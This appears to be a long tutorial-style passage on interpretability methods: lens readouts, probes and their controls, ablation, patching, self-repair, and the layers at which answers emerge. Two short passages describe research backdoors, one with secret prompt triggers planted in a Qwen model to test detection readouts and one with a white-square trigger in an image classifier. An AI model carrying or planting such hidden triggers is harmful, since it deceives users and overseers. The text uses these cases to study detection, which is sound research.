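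Multiple-choice tests make chance hits much more common. If a readout compares only the letters A and B, one of them will score higher at every layer, even where the state holds nothing about the question. If A scores higher at every layer before the last, and the model finally chooses A on half the questions, the readout will match the final choice on that half from layer 1 onwards. Requiring the answer to stay on top until the end doesn't remove these matches, because A stays on top through every layer on those questions.

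Ranking the full vocabulary avoids this but can make the answer look late. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which tests language models as fake-news detectors, reports results using both methods. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, even though A might already have been well ahead of B further down the list. The two methods' results differed by at most about 0.05 on the paper's main calibration measures. They showed opposite directions for one small effect, from which the paper draws no conclusion.

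A researcher can still compare the logits of the two letters, but subtract the model's constant preference for one of them. If the logit of A at some layer exceeds that of B by 3.0 on average across questions, and by 3.4 on the question of interest, only 0.4 of the lead is specific to that question. The researcher can also ask the same question with the options in reverse order. A state that holds the answer should then favour the other letter.

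### Answers that the reader computes

A stronger readout usually finds answers earlier, and a strong enough one no longer needs the model to have done anything. Take a model that always outputs its top token, so that the prompt determines the answer. Write $X$ for the prompt, $S$ for the hidden states at all positions after some layer, and $A$ for the model's eventual answer. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, says that processing a message can't add information about anything else. Because the model computes $S$ from $X$ alone,

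$$I(A;S) \le I(A;X)$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The embeddings of "7x24=" therefore hold all the information about 168 that the model will ever have, before the first layer has run. Someone with a complete multiplication table could read the answer from them.

A single position is different because attention can bring it information from earlier positions. Before the first layer, the state at the equals sign is the same for every pair of factors, so no reader could get the product from it. After attention copies in both factors, an unlimited reader can multiply them, whether or not the model has. Its success would show that the factors have reached that position, but not that the product has.

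Mutual information places no limit on how much work the reader does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, add one. They fix a class of allowed readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers, and ask how well the best reader in the class can predict the answer with and without the state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to A) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(A)\big] \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(A \mid S)\big]$$

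The first term is the loss of a reader without access to the state, and the second is the loss of a reader with access. With four equally likely answers, the first loss is 2 bits. If the best linear reader gives the right answer a probability of one half on every question, the second loss is 1 bit, so the state holds 1 bit of information that linear readers can use. A larger network might get the full 2 bits from the same state.

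Usable information can increase as the model computes, unlike mutual information over the whole state. For example, a linear reader may get little use from two factors stored side by side, but it can use their product directly. This fits the idea that the layers make progress towards an answer, but it also means that "available" information is always information available to a stated class of readers.

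At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, how well the coming digit can be read depends heavily on the method. In the experiment Batson was discussing, the logit lens gave that digit a very low probability, while a linear probe ranked it first about 51% of the time and in the top three 90% of the time. Another reader, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, turns a single hidden state into an English description. Its descriptions usually mentioned a different multiplication problem, whose stated result had the right digit in the right place in 90.5% of cases, against 15% for shuffled pairings. This reader was fine-tuned from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may well be able to multiply on its own. When patched in at layer 20, Batson's substitute answers hardly ever appeared in the model's output. The descriptions therefore showed the digit before the layer where patching took effect, and the logit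 lens showed it after.

Questions that the model gets wrong help show whether a decoder is reading the model's state or solving the problem itself. If it is solving the problem, it should tend to give the correct answer, and if it is reading the state, it should give the model's mistake. The same experimenter examined 137 wrong digits and found that the decoder's descriptions pointed to the model's wrong digit in 64% of cases and to the correct digit in under 1%. This is good evidence that the decoder wasn't just doing the sums correctly itself, although a decoder built from the same model might repeat some of its mistakes.

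The tuned lens is far less powerful, since an affine map can't do much computation, but it still learns from training what usually follows a given kind of state. For example, a middle-layer state might hold only the fact that the next word will be a colour. If the model outputs red after 60% of such states, blue after 30% and green after 10%, the lens minimises its training loss by giving those same probabilities, so it always ranks red first. On the 60% of prompts where the model outputs red, the answer then seems to have settled at this layer, even though the state doesn't yet hold anything that distinguishes red from blue.

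Gurnee and colleagues think something like this explains why the tuned lens showed "red" so early on their prompt about Mars. In their account, the lens predicts the kind of token that is coming, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, it showed the next letter of the sequence, while the Jacobian lens showed a series of intermediate concepts. A researcher can test for the problem by scoring common and rare answers separately. If "blue" becomes readable on the blue prompts as early as "red" does on the red ones, the averages can't explain the early readout.

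Belrose and colleagues offer evidence that the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most influenced the lens and erased each one from the model's states by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another input, and the outputs of the lens and the model changed in similar ways, especially at later layers.

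This is evidence against the suspicion that the lens relies on cues the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show when the model reached the answer. A direction that represents "a colour comes next" would influence both the lens and the model, so it would pass these tests even if the state didn't yet distinguish red from blue.

### Controls for probes and lenses

Probes need the most care, because researchers train them on the labels they are meant to recover. The minimum check is to test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on. A second check is to shuffle the labels and train again, which shows how well the same probe does when the states have no real connection to the answers. Neither check detects a probe that has learned to work out the answer from the input itself. For example, if the states contain only a country's name, a probe could learn the capitals during training and then give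 the right one for new sentences about the same countries.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control for probes that memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang train one probe to label words with their part of speech. As a control task, they give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe of the same design to predict these labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both could have memorised the real labels too. For capitals, the equivalent would be to assign each country a random capital and test whether a probe can learn the pairs.

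Simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at identifying parts of speech, and about as accurate. The networks were more accurate on a harder task, identifying which words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective while losing a little accuracy. Restricting a probe therefore makes it less likely to compute the answer itself, but more likely to miss an answer the model stores in a complicated form.

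Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states hold no information about random labels. They do hold some, because the labels depend on the word's identity, which hidden states carry.

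*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This total includes the bits used to describe the probe, or those used for the examples it needs to learn from. A probe that succeeds only by memorising therefore scores badly, and no separate control task is needed.

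For chains of thought, the control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the chain will recover the answer. Patching in states from early in the chain succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states.

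The paper scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers it examined beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must have detected something besides position.

Planting a known signal in a model directly tests whether a readout can find it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They also trained matched control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when compared with the original model, but also appeared in the controls. In one of them, a method for finding the trigger ranked it just as high in the control model, because training on prompts with the trigger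 had taught that model to recognise it too. These readouts decode differences between models, but the same design would work for readouts of answers, with a matched run that contains the same question words but does not require the same answer.

Comparing several readouts helps only if they have different weaknesses. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output by definition, so a match there verifies the code but not the lens's accuracy at earlier layers. *Silent Dissent* therefore leaves that layer out of its comparisons. Agreement between a logit lens and a barely trained tuned lens is also weak evidence, because the two are likely to share weaknesses. A lens and an intervention can fail independently, so Batson's comparison could reveal a delay of several layers that a second, similar lens might have shared.

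## How is it tested whether a step is needed, and why can a readable answer fail to settle it?

To find out whether the answer depends on a step, a researcher has to change that step, let the model finish, and compare the new answer with the old one. The result depends on what the researcher replaces the step with and how the rest of the model responds.

### Removing or replacing a step

Researchers use *ablation* for both setting a hidden state to zero and skipping a layer, so a reader has to check which one a paper means. The two remove very different amounts. In GPT-2, zeroing the hidden state after layer 20 deletes the token's embedding and everything that twenty layers have added at that position. Skipping layer 20 deletes only that layer's update, and the rest of the running sum passes on to layer 21.

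The researcher also chooses a replacement. A vector of zeros needs no data and works the same way for every model. An average over many inputs removes whatever is particular to the current input and keeps what the inputs share. The researcher can also copy in the state the model computed on another input, which is called *patching*. Researchers often call it *resampling* when they draw the other input at random from a dataset, and *interchange* when they pick one that differs in a known way.

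An interchange is a stronger test than the others because it should produce a particular new answer if the step is needed. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", general damage to the model might also have stopped it from answering 8, but would probably not have made it answer 6.

All these interventions hold fixed the input, the model's weights, every state computed before the change, and the states at other positions in the same layer. The model then recomputes everything that depends on the altered state, and attention can carry the change to later positions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the resulting change in the output the *total effect*.

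To measure the *direct effect* rather than the total effect, the researcher also holds every other component's output at its original value, so the change can reach the model's output only through the running sum. A layer that produces information for later layers to use can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect.

### Flip rate, necessity and sufficiency

Li and colleagues summarise an intervention over many questions with the *flip rate*, the share of examples whose answer changes:

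$$\mathrm{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $y_i$ is the model's normal answer to question $i$, and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is its answer after the researcher changes step $t$. The bracket equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. If the answer changes on 30 of 200 questions, the flip rate is 15%, and under that replacement the model needed the step on those 30 questions.

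A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure lost accuracy. If 30 answers change, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. The flip rate also misses changes in confidence. If an intervention lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer stays the same and no flip is counted. A model that samples its tokens at random can also give two different answers without any intervention, so Li and colleagues avoid randomness where they can and otherwise use the same random seed for both runs.

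A test of *necessity* removes one part and keeps the rest. A test of *sufficiency* keeps one part and removes the rest, and the part is sufficient if the answer stays the same. Neither property implies the other. A password may be necessary for logging in to a bank account but not sufficient, because the bank also asks for a code. If two keys open the same door, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary.

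To test whether a prefix is sufficient, the researcher keeps the beginning of the computation and cuts off everything after it. They then need a way to turn the unfinished state into an answer, which could be the model's own unembedding, a trained map or a forced answer. A prefix that is sufficient with one of these methods may not be sufficient with another.

### Adding three digits

An answer being readable early doesn't prove that the model uses the state that holds it, or that the model doesn't need the later steps, though people tend to draw these conclusions. We can show that neither follows by using a small invented task in which we know every step.

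Suppose a model receives three independent random digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, with all ten values equally likely for each. It must output the last digit of their sum, $(a+b+c) \bmod 10$. It first stores $s = (a+b) \bmod 10$ and then adds $c$. For the digits 3, 4 and 5, $s$ is 7 and the answer is 2.

The stored digit $s$ carries no information about the answer. When $s$ is 7, the answer is 7 if $c$ is 0, 8 if $c$ is 1, and so on, with all ten digits equally likely. Even the best possible prediction from $s$ is therefore right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet if a researcher overwrites $s$ with a random digit, the answer changes unless that digit happens to equal $s$, so the flip rate is 90%. Someone who looked only for states that reveal the answer would miss this step, even though the model needs it to do the sum.

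Suppose the model has finished the sum and stores the answer in two places. Its output step gives 6 points to the digit in copy A and 5 points to the digit in copy B, then outputs the digit with the most points. A researcher can decode the answer from either copy without error. If the researcher blanks one copy, the correct digit still gets the most points from the other, so the flip rate is zero. If the researcher blanks both, all ten digits tie, and a random choice among them differs from the original answer 90% of the time.

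Both copies contribute points in every normal run, yet blanking either one alone gives a flip rate of zero. Blanking a copy that no later step reads would give the same result, so this test can't show whether a copy is used.

Being able to read the answer early doesn't make the later steps unnecessary either. Suppose the hidden state has twenty numbers, and the unembedding uses only the first ten, one for each digit. A middle step marks the answer among the last ten numbers, and a later step copies those ten to the first ten. Between these steps, a linear probe recovers the answer every time, while the logit lens gives all ten digits the same score. If a researcher skips the copying step, the model's output is also a ten-way tie, and the flip rate is again 90%. An engineer could replace the copying step with the probe, but only because the probe would do the same job.

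The table sorts the states in this task by whether a reader can recover the answer from them and whether the model's answer depends on them.

| | Changing the state alone changes the answer | Changing the state alone changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer decodable from the state** | The only copy of the answer, even if it lies where the unembedding doesn't use it | One of two copies of the answer, if the researcher blanks it |
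| **Answer not decodable from the state** | $(a+b) \bmod 10$, before the model adds $c$ | A leftover copy of $a$, after the model has added it in |

### Removing information that a probe can read

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which cell of this table a state belongs to. For any property a probe can detect, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed finding out by removing the property from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model does at its normal task.

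They tested BERT, an older Google model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. First, they trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. They then deleted from every state the directions the probe relied on and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label, which meant no linear probe could recover the property. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

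Deleting directions does damage regardless of what information they hold, so Elazar and colleagues also delete the same number of random directions as a control. If this hurts the model just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. In a further control, they give the correct label back to the model and retrain the prediction layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage.

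BERT relied heavily on information about parts of speech to predict words. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information, using twelve broad classes, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. They also removed information about where phrases start, such as at "the" in "the old house". A probe could detect phrase starts at the last layer with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but word prediction from that layer did not need this information. Prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the removal and 94.2% after it.

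Across the six properties in the study, how well a probe reads a property shows no link to how much removing it lowers accuracy (the rank correlation is about −0.09). But six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the experiment was poorly suited to one of them, the grammatical relations between words. To remove these, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%.

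The phrase result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the main test. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but in the opposite direction from the main test. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carry that information in the last layer without using it there. An intervention at the last layer couldn't detect the earlier use.

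Amnesic probing starts from a property that a researcher has chosen. *Causal basis extraction*, which Belrose and colleagues developed for the tuned lens, starts from the readout and searches for whatever it relies on. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the average change in the function's output distribution when they erase that direction from the hidden state $h$:

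$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ is the state with its value along $v$ set to the dataset average. With the tuned lens as $f$, an optimiser finds the direction with the most influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. In Pythia 410M, the influence of these directions on the lens closely tracked their influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

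The match is weaker for directions that hardly affect the lens. Erasing any of them still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits on average. We would expect this if a state also holds information for later steps, like the digit $s$, but the experiment doesn't show what those directions contain.

Belrose and colleagues tested both lenses on Pythia 160M by swapping in values from another input. At every layer, the resulting shifts in the model's output matched the shifts in the tuned lens's predictions somewhat better than those in the logit lens's. But all these measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that the model needed a particular early answer on a particular question.

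### Replacements that the model never meets

An intervention can change the answer just because the new state is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Belrose and colleagues describe how setting a direction to zero can do this. Suppose that a direction has a value close to 10 for every input, and that the later layers depend on this constant. The value carries no information about the question, but setting it to zero would badly harm the model, so a researcher might conclude that the direction holds important information. Setting it to its average would do almost no harm, which is why Belrose and colleagues erase directions that way.

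Replacing a value with its average can be just as artificial. If the adding model stores $s$ as an ordinary number, its average is 4.5, which isn't a digit, and nothing in the model's training determines what 4.5 plus 5 should produce. Zero is a normal digit, so setting $s$ to 0 doesn't remove it but makes the next step run as if $a + b$ ended in 0.

A state from another input is at least one that the model produces itself, though it may not fit the rest of the run. In the adding model, the pairs 3, 4 and 9, 8 both give $s = 7$, so patching the state from one pair into a run on the other should not change the answer. If it does, the patch has disturbed something besides $s$.

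Removing a component can even make the model more confident. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace this to the final normalisation, which divides by the overall size of the activations. Suppose the raw score of the correct token is 20 and the size is 10, so the logit is 2. One component supports the correct token by contributing 1 of the 20. If removing it also reduces the size to 9, the logit rises to 19/9, or about 2.1.

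Rushing and Nanda measured this for *attention heads*, the units that work side by side within an attention layer. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The overall size shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

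The choice of replacement can decide whether a step looks needed. In the adding model with two copies of the answer, blanking copy A never changes the output. But if the researcher patches copy A with the answer to another sum, that digit gets 6 points and the right digit gets only 5 from copy B. The output then changes whenever the two answers differ, which is 90% of the time. The flip rate is therefore 0% with blanking and 90% with patching. Both figures are correct, because blanking tests whether the model can do without copy A, while patching tests whether the output follows copy A when the copies disagree.

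Li and colleagues compared six replacements for steps in a model that reasons in latent steps: zeros, the average over all steps, the average for the particular step, and three versions with random noise. The steps that were most sensitive under one replacement were generally also the most sensitive under the others, but the flip rates differed and were usually lower for weaker or noisier replacements. This suggests that a ranking of steps within one experiment is fairly trustworthy, but that flip rates can't be compared between papers that use different replacements.

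### Components that compensate for damage

Even a well-chosen replacement can seem to have no effect because other parts of the model compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first was how much the layer's update adds to the top token's logit, calculated with the model's own unembedding, which closely approximates the direct effect. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the update with updates from other prompts.

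For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that build on it. In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention update at layer 18, and the attention update at layer 20 then contributed far more than usual. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

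Feed-forward networks late in the model also played a part. Many of them normally push the top token's logit down, but they did so less when an earlier layer contributed less. These responses were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that normally adds 1.0 to the logit would then seem to add only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues use a small equation to show why a missing effect is ambiguous. Let a component output $x$, which in a normal run equals some input $u$, and let a later component add $f$:

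$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels $x$. The output is 0 in every run, and removing $x$ makes no difference because $x$ never had any influence. Alternatively, $f$ could be 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x$ is removed. The output is then $u$ in every run, and removing $x$ again makes no difference, even though $x$ supplied the entire output in the normal run. Ablation therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

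For this reason, a flip rate near zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to have a backup. If so, ablation would tend to underestimate the components that matter most.

Rushing and Nanda also found the effect on ordinary text, in models from several families, when they removed only single attention heads. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better on that token without the head.

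Some of this repair comes from the change in the final normalisation rather than from a backup, and Rushing and Nanda estimate that this change may account for about 30% of it. Researchers don't know why the repair happens. One early guess was *dropout*, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages redundancy, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it.

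Layers also partly undo each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that each pair of layers adds to the running sum. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both updates have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Two random directions in a state the size of Llama 3.1 8B's would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

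Patrawala and colleagues report that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the size of the previous layer's update, and that in some directions it reverses that update one for one. Removing a layer would therefore have no lasting effect in those directions, because the next layer would have erased that part of its update anyway. This matches the case $f = -x$, in which the contribution disappears. A lens applied between two such layers could also show a token that the next layer removes, which is another reason to be careful with readouts.

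Single ablations can be misleading about many layers at once. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Skipping the first layer did serious harm, but skipping any other barely affected the model's predictions. Each of those 31 layers looks dispensable on its own, but nobody would expect the model to work with all 31 removed. One remedy is to remove several layers at once, as with the two copies of the answer. But 32 layers give 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, so researchers can rarely try every combination.

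### Punctuation in three models

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested the same states for both necessity and sufficiency, partly because of the Hydra effect. They trained three small models (GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model for code and Google's Gemma) to answer simple logic questions. A typical prompt states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round. The model answers true, false or unknown. After training, all three models were right at least 93% of the time.

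Earlier research had suggested that models gather information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. To test necessity, Chauhan and colleagues zeroed only the states at the full stops and the question mark at one layer. To test sufficiency, they kept those states and zeroed all the others. They measured accuracy rather than flip rate.

In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of the twelve layers. From layer 7 onwards, the model still answered well when almost nothing but punctuation was left. In the DeepSeek model, the punctuation was sufficient at the first and last layers but necessary only at the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient at three layers but not necessary at any of them. At those three layers, Gemma's other states must also hold enough to answer the question, like the second copy in the adding model. A researcher who ran only the necessity test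 there could easily have concluded that the punctuation states held nothing useful.

A patching experiment by Chauhan and colleagues suggests something similar. They replaced the state at the first full stop with the state from another prompt and asked about a fact in that other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the other prompt jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. The patch had little effect on Gemma at any layer.

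It is less clear why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues speculate that small models with short context windows compress a sentence into its punctuation, while larger ones spread the information out. But they also trained the models differently, retraining all of GPT-2's weights and making only small additions to the weights of the other two. They say in their limitations section that the necessity and sufficiency analysis is restricted to GPT-2, so the comparison between models deserves less weight than the GPT-2 results.

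Whether one token's state is sufficient can depend on which other states the researcher sets to zero. At layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy was high when they zeroed every state except the question mark, but low when they zeroed only the full stops, even though the second test left more of the model's normal states in place. They suggest that the extra states dilute the question mark. In a follow-up, accuracy fell steadily as they restored a larger share of the other tokens.

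## At which layer does an answer appear, and what do the later layers still do?

How early a readout recovers a prediction depends on the kind of token that comes next. The word "the" can be the top prediction after a few layers, while the first token of a name the model must recall may take more than twenty. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared such cases in four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The last three have 32 layers each. They used the tuned lens as their readout, with maps its developers had already trained for these models.

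### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency in English Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. They then gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the lens's top token after every layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens ranked first in more than 75% of the readings after layer 1, but in only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early readings differed from the model's final prediction. The paper calls this share a "decision flip rate". Unlike the flip rates in the previous section, it counts disagreements between the lens and the output, without any intervention. When the early reading was a rare token, outside the thousand most common, it almost never matched the final prediction.

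Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine once more context is available. A common word is the best guess when little is known about the sentence, but the tuned lens also falls back on averages when a state contains little information it can use, as in the earlier example of the colour red. Its early readings therefore don't show that the model represents any guess. The untrained logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first in early layers, which the paper attributes to that lens's known failures there.

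Gupta and colleagues checked whether common tokens had dominated the lens's training by training a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted a thousand times less in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so its frequency there is less likely to be a training artefact. They did not remove the early prediction from the state, so we don't know whether the later layers use it.

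### Function words, content words and facts

The next table gives the average first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual token first.

| Token the model goes on to produce | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| Fact that fits in one token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 | 25 |

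Determiners seem to appear at earlier layers than nouns partly because of the lens's early guesses. If a lens shows "the" at early layers after nearly every passage, it will seem to predict the word early whenever the model goes on to write it. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer after which a token stayed near the top of the ranking, and found a similar order, but a default guess such as "the" can also stay there through the last layer.

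To test facts, they used prompts such as one asking where the Statue of Liberty is, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. For three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia-6.9B's first token became readable at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The model computes each token in a separate pass, so its input already contains "New York" when it computes "City", and ordinary word patterns may be enough to predict the rest. The model probably recalls the place mostly during the pass for the first token.

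The first token of a longer fact also took more layers to become readable than a one-token fact. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name before it can begin. But the two groups contain different facts, and the longer names may be less familiar. The gap also disappeared for wrong answers, where they used another language model to mark the end of each fact. Even there, later tokens became readable at earlier layers than the first token, so this pattern is better supported than the gap between longer and one-token facts.

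The paper supports these results with what it calls early-exit experiments. For each layer, it counts how often the tuned lens's top token matches the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. The model still ran to its last layer every time, and the experiments used the same lens, so they restate the earlier readings as match rates and don't test them independently.

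Arithmetic answers become readable even later. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 study of addition, examined a model whose last layer is layer 44. For large sums, the top predictions had moved closer in size to the correct result by layer 28, and the correct result itself appeared around layers 35 to 40. Its probability rose sharply again in the last layer. Small sums appeared from layer 26 and were the top prediction by about layer 34. If this readout lags as the logit lens did in Batson's multiplication test, the model may have computed the sums somewhat earlier.

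### Choosing among the options

Multiple-choice questions provide the best evidence that what a model does changes partway through its layers, because Gupta and colleagues both read out predictions and intervened at the same layers. They used four tasks, including MMLU exam questions with options A to D and film reviews that the model labels "positive" or "negative". Each prompt contained four worked examples.

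The valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the model, and the second half determined which of them ranked first. On MMLU, the top-ranked letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, and the middle layers tended to rank A first. On the reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the answer position from a run on a review into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. By then the copied state determined which set of words the answer came from, and the remaining layers did not change the answer back to a letter, although the exam question was still available at earlier positions.

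They compared this change with the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked all the valid options at the top. The two agreed well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late, because similar but invalid tokens, such as "neutral" and a lower-case letter, ranked above one of the valid options.

The patch is good evidence that the models settle the answer's format by about the middle layer. It gives little evidence about when they choose between A and B, because the two runs came from different tasks. For that, the paper relies on each letter's average rank over many questions, which could hide an early choice. If each letter is the answer to a quarter of the questions, all four will have similar averages even if the model settles every question at layer 18. Copying states between two exam questions with different answers would directly test when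 the model chooses a letter.

### When a middle layer is right and the last layer is wrong

Later layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, named this *overthinking* and studied it in image classifiers. They attached six small classifiers at different depths of a trained network and trained them on the correct labels, keeping the network's own weights unchanged.

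The VGG-16 network correctly labeled 59% of images in a test with 200 categories. On another 16%, at least one of the attached classifiers was right and the final layer was wrong. Accuracy would reach 75% only if someone who knew the answer picked the best of the seven predictions for each image. The most accurate attached classifier scored 59.3%, against 58.6% for the final layer, so the layers after it corrected about as many wrong labels as they introduced.

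A corrupted network gives clearer evidence. Kaya and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it label almost any image "dog" if there was a small white square in the corner. The fourth classifier was right on 87% of these images, the fifth on 76%, the sixth on 38% and the final layer on 12%. When they let the network stop as soon as a classifier was confident enough, accuracy rose to 84%, so the damage came from the later layers.

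Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for the same effect in language models in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave a model up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels consistently swapped, so that sports stories were labelled as business, for example, and then asked it to classify a new text. They read each layer with the logit lens and corrected for any constant bias toward particular labels.

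Prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong (swapped) ones gave similar accuracy in the early layers, before their accuracies diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all of the 14 datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with swapped ones. The ten other models, including Llama2-7B, showed the same pattern.

Reading layer 16 with the logit lens is the same as zeroing everything the later layers add, so this readout is also an intervention. With swapped labels, this intervention raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Zeroing only the late attention gave almost the same gain, while zeroing only the late feed-forward networks gave hardly any. With correct labels, cutting off the late layers lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points. The gains in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX were under 3 points, with standard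 errors of about 1.5 on each figure, so most of the evidence for this comparison comes from GPT-J.

Halawi and colleagues then searched the later layers for attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy those labels. They picked five such heads in GPT-J using an invented toy task. Removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples across the 14 real datasets, and did little harm when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads did not have this benefit. These experiments give much stronger evidence than the lens alone because they identify components that cause the late drop.

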